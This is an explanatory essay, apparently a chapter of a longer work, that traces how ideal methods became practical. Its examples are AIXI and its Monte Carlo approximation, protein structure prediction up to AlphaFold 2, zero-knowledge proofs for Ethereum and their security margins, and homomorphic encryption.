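$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m}}\sum_{o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}\big[r_t+\cdots+r_{t+m}\big]\sum_{q}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The last sum covers every program *q* that would produce exactly that history of observations and rewards in response to those actions. The rest is much like minimax, except that the agent averages over what the world might do, whereas a chess program assumes the opponent will make the best reply. Alignment theorists have since used AIXI as a model of a very capable agent with a fixed goal.

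If a program of *K* bits describes the environment, the expected squared error of AIXI's predictions, summed over all time, is at most *K* ln 2. For a 1,000-bit program, that limit is about 693, so large errors must eventually become rare.

### What the Monte Carlo version could do

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) built the first version of AIXI that could run on a computer. They replaced its planning with Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programs were already using. For prediction, they replaced the set of all programs with *context trees*, which predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits.

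A limit of five bits already allows 458,330 such trees, and the agent used limits of up to 96. But the trees share most of their branches, so an existing algorithm can compute the normalizing sum, a weighted sum over all the trees, exactly. The work grows only in proportion to the limit.

The agent started without knowing the rules of its environment. On eight small tasks, it came close to the best possible score and did at least as well as two rival learning programs. The table shows what it needed for four of the tasks.

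| Task | Steps of experience | Search time per move |
|---|---|---|
| Finding cheese in a small maze | 2,500 | 0.5 seconds |
| Listening for a tiger before opening one of two doors | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| Noughts and crosses against a random opponent | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds |
| Poker with three cards | 5,000,000 | 0.1 seconds |

The team also tried a version of the arcade game Pacman in which the agent saw only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but it didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

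These are very modest results for an approximation to an agent that can in theory learn any computable environment. Half a million steps is a lot of practice for noughts and crosses. Veness and colleagues say the agent can't realistically be expected to handle real images or sound, because context trees would need too much experience. They also had to make the agent try random moves during learning, because planning its exploration properly took too much computation.

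### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Large language models, which predict the next piece of text, are far more general than context trees. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, argue that these models approximate Solomonoff's ideal. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that they instead compress the statistical patterns in their training data and lose some of the detail.

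Good predictions on ordinary text can't settle whether a predictor approximates Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff's predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever a program can compute them, so any predictor that does well on some kind of data will make similar predictions on that data. A weather forecaster with a good record also approximates Solomonoff induction in this sense. Good predictions on unfamiliar sequences that short programs can generate would be stronger evidence.

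In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained neural networks on the output of randomly generated programs. This is amortized inference with programs as the hypotheses, and in the limit of perfect training it would give Solomonoff's predictor. Real training has to use programs that finish quickly, though, and commercial language models learn mostly from human text.

A standard language model also does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each piece of text, while the programs in Solomonoff's sum can run for any length of time. Models that write out intermediate steps can partly overcome this limit. But nobody has shown that a language model's errors stay within anything like the *K* ln 2 bound, so calling it an approximation to the ideal is mostly an analogy.

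### The dates for Bayesian inference and AIXI

| | Bayesian inference | AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| Specification date | 1763 | 2000 |
| Prototype date | 1984 | 2009 |
| Practical date | 1995 | None by December 2026 |
| Lag | 232 years | 26 years so far |

The prototype for Bayesian inference is the Gemans' image restoration, apparently the first use of MCMC to sample from a posterior, and the practical system is the first stable version of BUGS. The lag as defined is 232 years, but there were no computers for most of that time. Counting from the Metropolis algorithm gives 42 years, which is a fairer comparison with the 41 years for SAT because that count also starts from a method meant for computers.

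The Monte Carlo agent is only a prototype of AIXI, since nobody relies on it. For Solomonoff induction alone, the lag would be about sixty years if language models counted as the practical version. Otherwise, there is no practical version yet.

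## How was protein structure predicted without simulating the physics?

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists call the amino acids in the chain *residues*, and there are 20 common kinds. Reading a protein's sequence of residues takes little work, but measuring its shape in a laboratory can take years.

Since the 1960s, scientists have known in principle how to compute a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence by simulating the physics of every atom. AlphaFold 2, the program that made structure prediction practical in 2020, learned from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had already measured, and it doesn't simulate folding. Champion chess programs, by contrast, still search the tree of moves, as Shannon's ideal method does.

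### Anfinsen's hypothesis

In 1961 Christian Anfinsen and colleagues used chemicals to unfold the enzyme ribonuclease, which stopped it working. When they removed the chemicals, the chain folded again and the enzyme recovered. Nothing else from the cell was present, so the amino-acid sequence alone seemed to determine the shape. *An Outlook on the Complexity of Protein Morphogenesis in Health and Disease* dates the protein-folding problem from their paper on the experiment. The experiment was more complicated than many textbooks suggest. According to *The Anfinsen Dogma*, ribonuclease recovers fully only in a solution that lets the sulphur bonds in the chain rearrange.

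Anfinsen's *thermodynamic hypothesis* is that a protein's natural shape is the one with the lowest free energy in its normal surroundings. Free energy is energy corrected for the disorder of the chain and the water around it. A computer could therefore search every shape for the lowest free energy, or it could imitate the folding itself. The second method is *molecular dynamics*:

1. Start with a position and a velocity for every atom in the chain and the surrounding water.
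2. Compute the force on each atom from the energy *E* of the whole arrangement, using $F_i = -\partial E/\partial x_i$.
3. Move every atom as Newton's laws require over about two femtoseconds (2 × 10^−15 seconds).
4. Return to step 2, and stop when the chain has settled into a shape.

The time step must be this short because the bonds between atoms vibrate very quickly. A protein that folds in a millisecond therefore needs about 5 × 10^11 rounds. Quantum mechanics gives an exact formula for *E*, but evaluating it takes far too much computation, so real programs use a *force field*, a simpler formula with fitted constants.

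### Levinthal's count

In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein can't find its shape by trying them all. Suppose each of 100 residues has only three possible positions. The number of shapes is

$$3^{100} \approx 5 \times 10^{47}.$$

Trying every possible shape of the protein chain at ten trillion a second would take about 1.6 × 10^27 years, yet real proteins often fold within seconds or even milliseconds. This is *Levinthal's paradox*. Levinthal's answer, as *Protein Structure Prediction* describes it, was that neighbouring residues quickly form stable local structures, which guide the rest of the chain.

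A slight bias towards the right positions is enough. Rose, in *Protein folding*, credits this result to Robert Zwanzig and colleagues. Suppose each wrong position costs twice the thermal energy, which is the typical energy of random molecular motion. Each of the two wrong positions is then only e^−2, or about 0.135, times as probable as the right one. The three in Levinthal's count shrinks to 1 + 2 × 0.135, or 1.27, and

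$$1.27^{100} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{10}.$$

At the same ten trillion shapes a second, the search now takes a few milliseconds.

A more physical theory treats folding like freezing, in which a small folded region grows. The barrier to growth depends on the region's surface, which increases as L^(2/3) for a chain of *L* residues. *Life in Phases* gives a folding time between 10 nanoseconds × exp(0.5 L^(2/3)) and 10 nanoseconds × exp(1.5 L^(2/3)). For 100 residues, that is between half a millisecond and 12 days. The range is too wide to predict how fast a given protein folds, but even its upper end is far shorter than the age of the universe.

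### Hardness proofs and real proteins

A more formal reason for pessimism came in 1993, when Fraenkel proved that folding is NP-complete in a simplified two-dimensional model. The best-known simplified model, the HP model, treats a protein as a string of beads on a grid. Each bead either repels water (H) or doesn't (P), and a fold scores one point for each pair of H beads that are adjacent on the grid but not in the string. The string HPPH scores nothing when straight and one point when bent into a square. In 1998 researchers proved that finding the best-scoring fold is NP-hard in two and three dimensions.

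These proofs cover the worst case over all possible strings. Real proteins are a small and unusual selection of those strings, because a chain that couldn't fold in a reasonable time would be useless to a cell. *The Role of Chemistry Across Disciplines From Humanities to Life Sciences* concludes that real folding is probably not NP-complete, since chains move toward lower energy and visit only a tiny fraction of the possible shapes. As with industrial SAT formulas, nobody yet knows exactly which property makes the real cases easier.

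### How far simulation got

Even without an exhaustive search, simulating the motion of every atom takes a lot of computation. Fraenkel quotes a 1988 figure of 150 hours on a mainframe to simulate one nanosecond of folding. At that rate, a millisecond would take 17,000 years. By the early 2000s, a single processor could simulate about a nanosecond a day, so a millisecond would still have taken more than 2,700 years.

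D. E. Shaw Research built a supercomputer called Anton to work on the problem. Shaw, Dror and colleagues designed its hardware solely for molecular dynamics, so that it could run simulations of about a millisecond, roughly a hundred times longer than earlier ones. According to C&EN's *Anton Supercomputer Proves Its Mettle*, Anton took about 100 days to simulate a millisecond for a system of tens of thousands of atoms.

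*Atomic-level characterization of the structural dynamics of proteins* (2010) reported the first results. Anton simulated a small folded protein, BPTI, for a millisecond, and simulated part of another protein as it repeatedly folded and unfolded. *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold* (Lindorff-Larsen, 2011) then reported simulations of 12 proteins of 10 to 80 residues, all with the same force field. Eleven folded to their measured structures. The twelfth was unstable, so the team replaced it with a close relative, which did fold. The simulations covered about 8 milliseconds in total and included more than 400 folding or unfolding events.

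Enough ordinary processors could also simulate proteins that fold slowly. In *Molecular simulation of ab initio protein folding for a millisecond folder NTL9(1-39)*, Voelz, Bowman and colleagues used many separate graphics processors to simulate a 39-residue protein that takes about 1.5 milliseconds to fold. Each run covered at most about 40 microseconds of simulated time, but folding starts at random moments, so the protein folded early in a few runs.

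These simulations are good evidence that Anfinsen's method works, at least for small proteins, but they were far from a practical system. Many human proteins have several hundred residues, and some proteins take seconds or longer to fold. Anton would have needed more than 270 years to simulate a single second, even with no more atoms than in these simulations.

### A blind test for predictions

Other researchers tried to predict a protein's final shape without simulating how it folds. By the early 1990s several groups had reported success, but some had tested their methods on proteins whose structures they already knew. In 1994 John Moult and others therefore started CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a contest that runs every two years. The organisers release the sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public. Teams submit predictions, and assessors compare them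 with the measured structures without knowing which team made each prediction.

Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, who were assessors in 2020, explain the main score, GDT-TS:

$$\text{GDT-TS} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}.$$

P_d is the percentage of residues within *d* ångströms of their true position after a program has laid the predicted structure over the real one. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the size of an atom. If 40% of residues are within one ångström, 65% within two, 85% within four and 98% within eight, the score is their average, 72. Very roughly, a random guess scores 20, a prediction with the right overall shape scores 50, and one as accurate as an experiment scores 95.

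The first contest went badly, and the only reliable technique was to find a related protein with a known structure and use it as a template. Energy minimization, the method that follows from Anfinsen's hypothesis, seemed to make the models worse. Later physics-based methods did well on some small proteins but failed on larger ones. Template methods improved for a few years, but progress largely stopped between 2002 and 2016.

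### Reading contacts from evolution

Researchers made progress by comparing protein sequences, which biologists were collecting in huge numbers. Suppose residues 12 and 80 touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes residue 12 bulkier, the protein may keep working only if residue 80 becomes smaller. Across related proteins in thousands of species, the two residues will therefore tend to change together. A program that detects such pairs can list which residues touch, and enough contacts determine the protein's shape.

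Researchers had this idea from the start of CASP, but their contact lists were poor. If residue 12 touches 80 and 80 touches 45, then 12 and 45 also vary together without touching. From about 2010, *direct coupling analysis* dealt with this by fitting one model to all positions at once:

$$P(a_1,\dots,a_L) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i h_i(a_i) + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}(a_i,a_j)\Big).$$

Here *a_i* is the kind of residue at position *i*, *h_i* reflects how common each kind is there, and *J_ij* measures the direct influence between positions *i* and *j*. A strong *J_ij* suggests that the two residues are in contact. *Z* is a normalizing sum over all 20^L possible sequences, so programs have to approximate it, just as in Bayesian inference.

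By 2017 neural networks could predict contacts well from fewer related sequences and could also estimate distances. Google DeepMind entered the 2018 contest with the first AlphaFold, which turned the predicted distances into an energy function for each protein and minimized it by gradient descent. This energy function was learned from data instead of derived from physics. AlphaFold won by more than the usual margin, but it had the best model for only about a third of the targets.

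### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 first collects related sequences and lines them up. An *attention* network, a design from language processing that learns which parts of its input to focus on, picks out informative sequences and drafts a map of the distances between residues. It uses the map to select the next sequences to process, and repeats both steps many times. A second network converts the result into atomic positions.

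The 2018 program learned to predict distances and then built the structure in a separate step. In AlphaFold 2, backpropagation adjusts every part together to reduce the error in the final structure. The table shows approximate GDT-TS scores on hard targets, and the targets differ from year to year.

| Contest | Best models for hard targets |
|---|---|
| Before 2018 | around 40 |
| 2018 | over 60 |
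| 2020, AlphaFold 2 | usually over 80 |
| 2020, all other teams | under 60 |

Across all its 2020 targets, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4. One assessor said the team was either close to solving the problem or had somehow cheated. Lupas and colleagues were able to test AlphaFold 2 on a receptor protein whose structure they had failed to work out from their X-ray data for almost ten years, because such data lack information that an approximate model can supply. They solved the structure readily with AlphaFold 2's prediction, while the other teams' models were too inaccurate to use.

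This success depended on structures that other people had measured and that the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, had collected since 1971. Lupas and colleagues put the public spending behind such data at many billions of dollars. RNA, a related molecule with far fewer known structures, gives a rough comparison. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) found that neural networks still did no better than traditional methods on RNA in the 2024 contest. They think the shortage of data is the more likely cause, though RNA may also be harder to predict.

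General-purpose AI hasn't removed the need for data either. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) found that the best coding agents predict structures reasonably well if they can search the databases, but much less accurately if they can't.

### A narrower problem than folding

AlphaFold 2 predicts the final shape of a protein chain, but not the path the chain takes to reach it or how the protein moves afterwards, both of which a simulation would show. Some critics objected that a real solution to the folding problem should also provide understanding. Lupas and colleagues call this a matter of semantics, which seems fair to a biologist who only needs the shape. But they also say the folding problem includes the path, the movements and the binding partners, so they consider AlphaFold 2 only a first step.

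Anfinsen assumed that each sequence has one working shape. Kryshtafovych and colleagues point out that many proteins have several, and that parts of others have no fixed shape at all. In the 2024 contest, assessors counted five of ten targets with multiple shapes as partial successes, and only one prediction of a previously unknown shape was highly accurate. In another test, entrants had to predict the range of positions that a flexible link between two parts of a protein can take. None of the 35 submissions came close to matching both sets of measurements.

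Molecular dynamics is still the standard for this kind of problem, according to the survey *Learning Structure, Energy, and Dynamics* (2026). Newer programs learn to generate a realistic set of shapes directly, often by training on snapshots from simulations. *OriDynamics* (November 2026) does this for complexes as well as single proteins.

### Complexes and binding in 2026

Predictions for single proteins now match the measured structures about as closely as measurement error allows. Most of the remaining poor predictions are for large proteins. Predictions for complexes of several proteins improved enormously in 2022, but *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that the leading teams reached high accuracy on only slightly more than half of the 2024 targets.

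It is especially difficult to predict how an antibody binds its target, because the two haven't evolved together and their sequences don't show which residues touch. The best team in 2024 combined AlphaFold with an older physics-based method for fitting molecules together, but its predictions were still poor for three of eight targets.

Drug designers also need to know where a small molecule attaches to a protein and how tightly. In 2024 AlphaFold 3 placed about half of the test molecules within one ångström, a realistic standard for chemists. Teams predicting how tightly molecules bind did much worse. The best ranking scored 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which means it put about 71% of pairs in the right order. Giving the teams the measured structures didn't help.

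In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of DeepMind, announced a system that predicts binding strength more accurately and much faster than the best physics-based methods. It also produces 2.3 times as many highly accurate antibody predictions as AlphaFold 3. The company had not yet begun clinical trials when it announced new funding in November (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

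CASP (2026) aimed its latest contest at these weak areas. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including antibody complexes. The team's program runs several prediction engines and picks the best candidate. But a ranking doesn't show how much accuracy has improved since 2024.

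### The dates for protein structure

| | Structure prediction by any method | Structure prediction by simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Specification date | 1961 | 1961 |
| Prototype date | 2018 | 2010 |
| Practical date | 2020 | None by December 2026 |
| Lag | 59 years | 65 years so far |

The specification dates from Anfinsen's experiment in 1961. Quantum mechanics already gave the energy of any arrangement of atoms, so a programmer with an impossibly large computer could have written a search for the lowest-energy structure, even though nobody had a usable force field. The prototype date is 2018 because, according to CASP, that year's contest was the first in which programs got the overall fold of most proteins right. Template methods had worked earlier, but only for proteins with known relatives.

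Protein structure prediction could also be said to have become practical in 2021, when DeepMind released the program and a free database of predictions. According to Isomorphic Labs, more than three million researchers have since used the database. If the starting point is direct coupling analysis instead of Anfinsen's work, the delay was only about ten years, the same as from Monte Carlo tree search to AlphaGo.

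## Can a practical version keep the guarantee of the ideal one?

A slightly inaccurate protein structure is still useful to a biologist. But the guarantee was the whole purpose of proofs that a computer has done a calculation correctly, and of encryption that lets a computer work on data it can't read. Both are now fast enough for some uses, partly because researchers accepted less certain guarantees.

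### Checking a sum without adding it up

Suppose a small computer sends a long calculation to a large one that might return a wrong answer. Repeating the calculation to check the answer would defeat the purpose of sending it. Two groups of theorists introduced a solution in 1985, the *interactive proof*, in which the small computer (the *verifier*) checks the answer by sending random questions to the large one (the *prover*). Proposals for supervising AI systems through debate use this theory.

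The sum-check protocol, from about 1990, uses random questions that can expose a false answer. Suppose the prover claims that g(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy adds up to 9 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The prover adds up the two cases for *y* and sends the result as a formula in *x*, which is 7x + 1.
2. The verifier checks that *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 give 1 + 8 = 9. It then picks a random number, say *x* = 5, for which the formula gives 36.
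3. The prover sends g(5, y), which is 10 + 16y.
4. The verifier checks that *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 give 10 + 26 = 36. It picks *y* = 4, for which the formula gives 74, and computes g(5, 4) itself. That is also 74, so it accepts.

A prover that claimed 10 would have to send a different formula in step 1, such as 8x + 1. Two different lines cross at most once, so for a random *x* the prover almost always has to defend another false claim, here 41 instead of 36. The verifier computes the true value in the last step and detects the false claim.

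Real protocols work with remainders modulo a large prime *p*. For *n* variables, none of them squared, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most *n*/*p*. With 100 variables the sum has 2^100 terms, but the verifier needs only 100 rounds. If *p* is about 2 × 10^18, the probability that it accepts a false claim is less than 1 in 10^16. The prover still has to add up all 2^100 terms.

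### Proofs that need only a few spot checks

A *probabilistically checkable proof* (PCP) is a proof that a verifier can check by reading a few randomly chosen parts of it. In 1991, László Babai and colleagues proposed using such proofs to let one reliable PC check the work of many supercomputers.

The prover starts with a transcript of the calculation, which lists every intermediate value. Spot checks on it would probably miss a single wrong bit, so the prover encodes the transcript. One simple encoding has an entry for every selection of bits from the transcript, recording whether the selection contains an odd number of ones. If two transcripts differ in one bit, their encodings differ in half of the entries, because half of the selections include that bit.

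The PCP theorem of 1992 and later refinements showed that a suitably encoded proof can be checked by reading just three randomly chosen bits. One check can miss a false proof about half the time, but twenty checks reduce that chance to about one in a million.

The proof was far too long to write out, because the simple encoding of a 1,000-bit transcript has 2^1000 entries. Theorists found much shorter encodings, but they were extremely complicated. Walfish and Blumberg, in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, say the early proofs would have taken thousands of years to generate and check.

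### The 2011 prototype

Two theoretical ideas made a prototype possible. In Joe Kilian's 1992 scheme, the prover keeps the proof and reveals only the bits the verifier asks for. The prover first *commits* to the proof cryptographically, so it cannot change the proof halfway through. In 2007 Yuval Ishai and colleagues showed that the prover could commit to the simple, enormous encoding without writing it out, because it can calculate any entry from the transcript on request.

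Kilian's idea weakened the guarantee. The original proofs held against a prover with unlimited computing power, but such a prover could break the commitment used in Kilian's version. Cryptographers call the weaker version an *argument*.

In *Toward practical and unconditional verification of remote computations* (2011), Setty, Blumberg and Walfish turned these ideas into a working program for multiplying two *m* × *m* matrices. The worst of their earlier designs required the prover to take more than 10¹⁶ × *m*⁹ steps. The table shows what they changed.

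| Change | Kind of step | Saving for the prover | Security proved in 2011? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits that work on numbers instead of single bits | Known theory, newly applied | About 10^8-fold | Yes |
| Gates that compute a whole sum of products | Engineering | About *m*²-fold | Yes |
| Checking many parts of the calculation in one batch | Engineering, with a small change to the proof | About 100-fold | Yes |
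| A cheaper way to hide the verifier's questions | New protocol | A very large constant | No |
| Reusing hidden questions after a one-time setup | New protocol | Depends on how often they are reused | No |

These changes and the choice of Ishai's method reduced the work by more than eleven orders of magnitude. The verifier now did less work than it would have done multiplying the matrices itself, as long as *m* was above about 600. The prover did about 12*m* times the work of the multiplication alone, or 7,200 times for *m* = 600.

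The prototype already lacked part of the theoretical guarantee. Setty and colleagues had only heuristic arguments for the last two changes, and their batching method meant the chance of error could not go below one in 2^32.

Over the next few years, other groups added compilers for ordinary programs and a much more compact encoding of computations. Pinocchio, a 2013 system, took about 10 milliseconds to check a 128 × 128 matrix multiplication. Doing the multiplication exactly took 103 milliseconds, but doing it in ordinary floating-point arithmetic took 3.5. Pinocchio also needed a setup step so long that checking saved time overall only after thousands of multiplications. Walfish and Blumberg called the systems of this period "basically toys", mainly because the provers were still several orders of magnitude too slow.

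### From 16 minutes to 16 seconds

Blockchains provided a use that justified the extra work. Ethereum is a public ledger that a large network of computers, called *validators*, keeps in agreement. Each validator re-executes every transaction. The Ethereum Foundation's *Scaling Ethereum Without Compromise* proposes that one prover process each block of transactions and publish a short proof for the others to check.

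A new block appears every 12 seconds and takes about 1.5 seconds to spread through the network. Gold (2025), in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #1*, therefore set a target of proving 99% of blocks within 10 seconds. The hardware had to cost at most $100,000 and draw at most 10 kilowatts, so that some people could run a prover at home.

Kadianakis (2025) reports in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* that by December 2025 proving time had fallen from 16 minutes to 16 seconds and cost by a factor of 45. On the target hardware, systems could prove 99% of blocks in under 10 seconds. Some of the improvement came from new theory. Succinct, which makes one of the systems, says in *SP1 Hypercube Is Now Live on Mainnet* that it cut the number of graphics processors it uses from 200 to 16 in six months. It credits new cryptographic techniques, including a different way of committing to data.

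Proofs for a blockchain must also work without a conversation, because thousands of validators can't each question the prover. Instead, the prover generates the "random" questions itself by putting its own messages through a *hash function*, which scrambles data unpredictably. The security argument treats the hash function as perfectly random, an idealization called the *random oracle model*. In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov constructed a contrived program for which a standard scheme of this kind accepted proofs of false results. Their example shows that the idealization can fail, though ordinary programs don't have the structure that the attack needs.

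### Why 100 bits might be 80

A proof system has *k* bits of security if forging a proof takes about 2^*k* attempts. An attacker who makes 10^18 attempts a second would need about 40,000 years to forge a proof at 100 bits, but only two weeks at 80.

Many of the systems for Ethereum store the transcript as the values of a polynomial at many points, which is called a Reed–Solomon code. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at few points, so a false transcript has to differ from every valid one in many places. If the fraction of wrong places is δ, the chance that *t* random checks all miss them is

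$$(1-\delta)^t.$$

To save work, these systems test one random mixture of many lists of values instead of testing each list. This is safe only if a mixture that looks almost valid implies that all the lists are almost valid. Mathematicians call this property a *proximity gap*. For these codes, they had proved it only for δ up to the *Johnson radius*, but designers assumed that it held up to a larger limit.

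For a code that doubles the length of the data, the proved limit on δ is 1 − √½, or about 0.29, and the conjectured limit is 0.5. Each check then adds half a bit of security under the proved limit and one bit under the conjectured limit. By this simplified count, 100 bits of security take 200 checks under the proved limit and 100 under the conjectured one. Every check adds data to the proof, so relying on the conjecture made proofs much shorter.

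Crites and Stewart (2025), in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, proved that the property fails near the larger limit. It may still hold for some values between the two limits, so a system with 100 checks would have between 50 and slightly under 100 bits of security. Kadianakis warned that an advertised 100 bits might really be 80. Mohnblatt (2025), in *Proximity Gaps*, recounts that many commentators called the result a huge blow. An episode of the podcast Zero Knowledge, however, describes the new results as slightly degrading conjectured security. The true limit is still unknown, so nobody knows which view is closer to the truth.

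A different code might avoid the problem. *Optimal Proximity Gap for Folded Reed–Solomon Codes via Subspace Designs* (2026) proves the property almost up to the larger limit for a related family of codes, but existing systems would have to be redesigned to use these codes.

### Did the 2026 security work succeed?

The Ethereum Foundation responded by asking for security that rests on theorems about the codes. It set three milestones for 2026:

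| Deadline | Required security | Largest proof |
|---|---|---|
| End of February | Analysis with a shared calculator, soundcalc | No limit set |
| End of May | 100 bits, proved | 600 KiB |
| December | 128 bits, proved, with a security argument for the whole system | 300 KiB |

In *zkEVM Security Sprint* (Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis, 2026), the Foundation moved the last deadline from the end of December to the start of the month to leave time for review. It doesn't appear to have announced whether the teams met the May or December targets.

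At least one team, Axiom, made progress on the May target. It announced that version 1.5.0 of its proof system, OpenVM, had 100 bits of provable security. Cantina's security review, *OpenVM v1.5.0*, then found that the version's settings did not strictly guarantee this, because the calculation relied on assumptions about the sizes of certain quantities. The reviewers rated the problem low risk, and the developers fixed it.

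In October 2026 OpenVM produced proofs in six to seven seconds on an Ethereum test network, using 16 graphics cards. But the engineer running the trial said validators should keep re-executing blocks and not rely on the proofs yet, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* (2026). The speed target seems to have been easier to meet than the security target.

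Proving the codes secure doesn't rule out programming mistakes. A proof shows that a set of numbers satisfies a system's equations, but programmers can leave an equation out. *Formally Verifying OpenVM's Keccak and SHA-2 Circuits* (Sun, 2026) describes such an omission in the cryptocurrency Zcash. The missing equation would have let someone spend the same coin repeatedly and create unlimited counterfeit money. The flaw went undetected through four years of testing and audits until a researcher found it with an AI model in 2026.

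Formal verification uses machine-checked proofs about the program itself. It can rule out missing constraints, but it also depends on assumptions. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, found an incorrectly implemented jump instruction in a system with such proofs. The theorem for that instruction assumed a condition that excluded the faulty cases, so the proof missed them, but an ordinary test suite caught them.

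### Computing on encrypted data

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a server calculate with encrypted data and return an encrypted answer. This hides the data from the server, which proofs of correct computation don't do. Ronald Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos raised the possibility in 1978. In 2009, Craig Gentry constructed the first *fully homomorphic encryption* scheme, which could handle any computation.

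A simpler scheme from 2010 shows what Gentry had to overcome. The secret key is an odd number *p*, and the encryption of a bit *b* is

$$c = b + 2r + pq,$$

where *r* is a small random number and *q* a large one. To decrypt, the owner takes the remainder after dividing by *p* and checks whether it is odd or even. The small remainder *b* + 2*r* is called the *noise*.

Suppose *p* = 101, which is far too small for real use. Two encryptions of 1 are 712, with noise 5, and 512, with noise 7. Their product, 364,544, leaves a remainder of 35 when divided by 101. Since 35 is odd, the product correctly decrypts to 1. But multiplying by 712 again raises the noise to 5 × 35 = 175. Since this is larger than 101, the remainder is 74, which is even, and the result wrongly decrypts to 0.

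Gentry's solution, called *bootstrapping*, gives the server an encrypted copy of the secret key. Before the noise grows too large, the server uses this copy to run the decryption procedure on encrypted data. Decryption removes the old noise, and because the procedure runs under encryption, the result is a new encryption of the same bit with a limited amount of noise. If the scheme can run its own decryption procedure plus one more operation before the noise grows too large, it can compute anything by bootstrapping repeatedly. Gentry had to assume that publishing an encryption of the key under itself was safe, and most later schemes make a similar assumption.

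In 2011 Gentry and Shai Halevi published a full implementation. Refreshing one bit took 30 seconds in a small setting and 30 minutes in a large one, with public keys of up to 2.3 gigabytes. The next year, Gentry, Halevi and Nigel Smart used a newer scheme to run AES, a standard encryption method, on encrypted data. This took 36 hours, but the program processed many 16-byte blocks at once, so the average was about 40 minutes per block.

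| Year | Time for one bootstrapping operation |
|---|---|
| 2011 | 30 seconds to 30 minutes |
| 2014 | Under 1 second |
| 2016 | Under 0.1 seconds |
| 2020 | About 13 milliseconds |

These times are for ordinary processors, and graphics processors are faster. Even at 13 milliseconds, an encrypted operation on one or two bits takes more than ten million times as long as an unencrypted one. The overhead is much smaller for schemes that process thousands of numbers at once and avoid bootstrapping. Such schemes are already used for narrow tasks. Microsoft's Edge browser has used one since 2021 to check whether passwords have leaked, and in 2024 Apple added one that lets an iPhone look up a caller without revealing the number to the server.

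### Faster encryption, weaker assumptions

New theory accounts for much of the improvement, and some of that theory also strengthened the guarantee. Gentry's first scheme relied on several assumptions that few people had studied. Starting in 2011, cryptographers replaced them with the assumption that *learning with errors* (LWE) is hard. LWE is the problem of solving a large system of linear equations whose answers contain small random errors. It is closely connected to well-studied worst-case problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

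Practical schemes used Ring-LWE, a version of LWE with extra algebraic structure. The program stores only *n* random numbers instead of a table of *n*², and generates the rest from them. For *n* = 1,024, that is about a thousand times fewer numbers to store. Designers chose key sizes assuming that the extra structure would not help an attacker much.

In November 2026 an AI model at Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that exploits the structure. For some versions of Ring-LWE it runs in *n*^{O(log n)} time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. The model found no improved attack on unstructured lattices, and none that runs on ordinary computers. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, breaking even the smaller of two current encryption standards based on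 structured lattices would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, recommends that users of those standards do nothing for now.

The new attack may be a greater concern for homomorphic encryption. It improves on older ones as *n* grows, and CIRG points out that those standards fix *n* at 256. Homomorphic schemes commonly use values in the thousands or tens of thousands. These larger values don't make an attack feasible, but the schemes' safety margin against quantum computers now needs recalculating. In *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026), Scott Aaronson recalls asking in 2022 why people wouldn't accept larger keys in exchange for a less structured problem, and never getting a fully convincing answer.

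A guarantee can also fail because people use a system in ways its designers didn't expect. CKKS, a popular homomorphic encryption scheme, saves time by computing approximate answers. In 2021 Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio showed that anyone who sees both the encrypted answer and its decryption may be able to recover the secret key, because the small error in the answer depends on the key. The original security proof was correct, but it covered only attackers who never see decrypted results.

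### When does a guarantee survive?

Faster chips and better compilers preserved both guarantees, because the theorems don't depend on how fast a machine runs the steps. Better circuits also preserved them when their designers proved that the circuits computed the same thing. SAT solvers kept exact answers through decades of unproved heuristics because a separate program can check each answer, so a bad heuristic only wastes time.

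The guarantees weakened where designers relied on an unproved conjecture to set a number, such as how many checks a proof needs or how long a key must be, and where the conditions of use differed from those in the theorem. Both kinds of weakening are hard to notice in normal operation. A chess program with a poor evaluation function loses games, but a proof system with 80 bits of security instead of 100 still accepts every honest proof, and its proofs are shorter. The weaker version therefore looks better on benchmarks for speed and size until someone finds an attack or disproves a conjecture.

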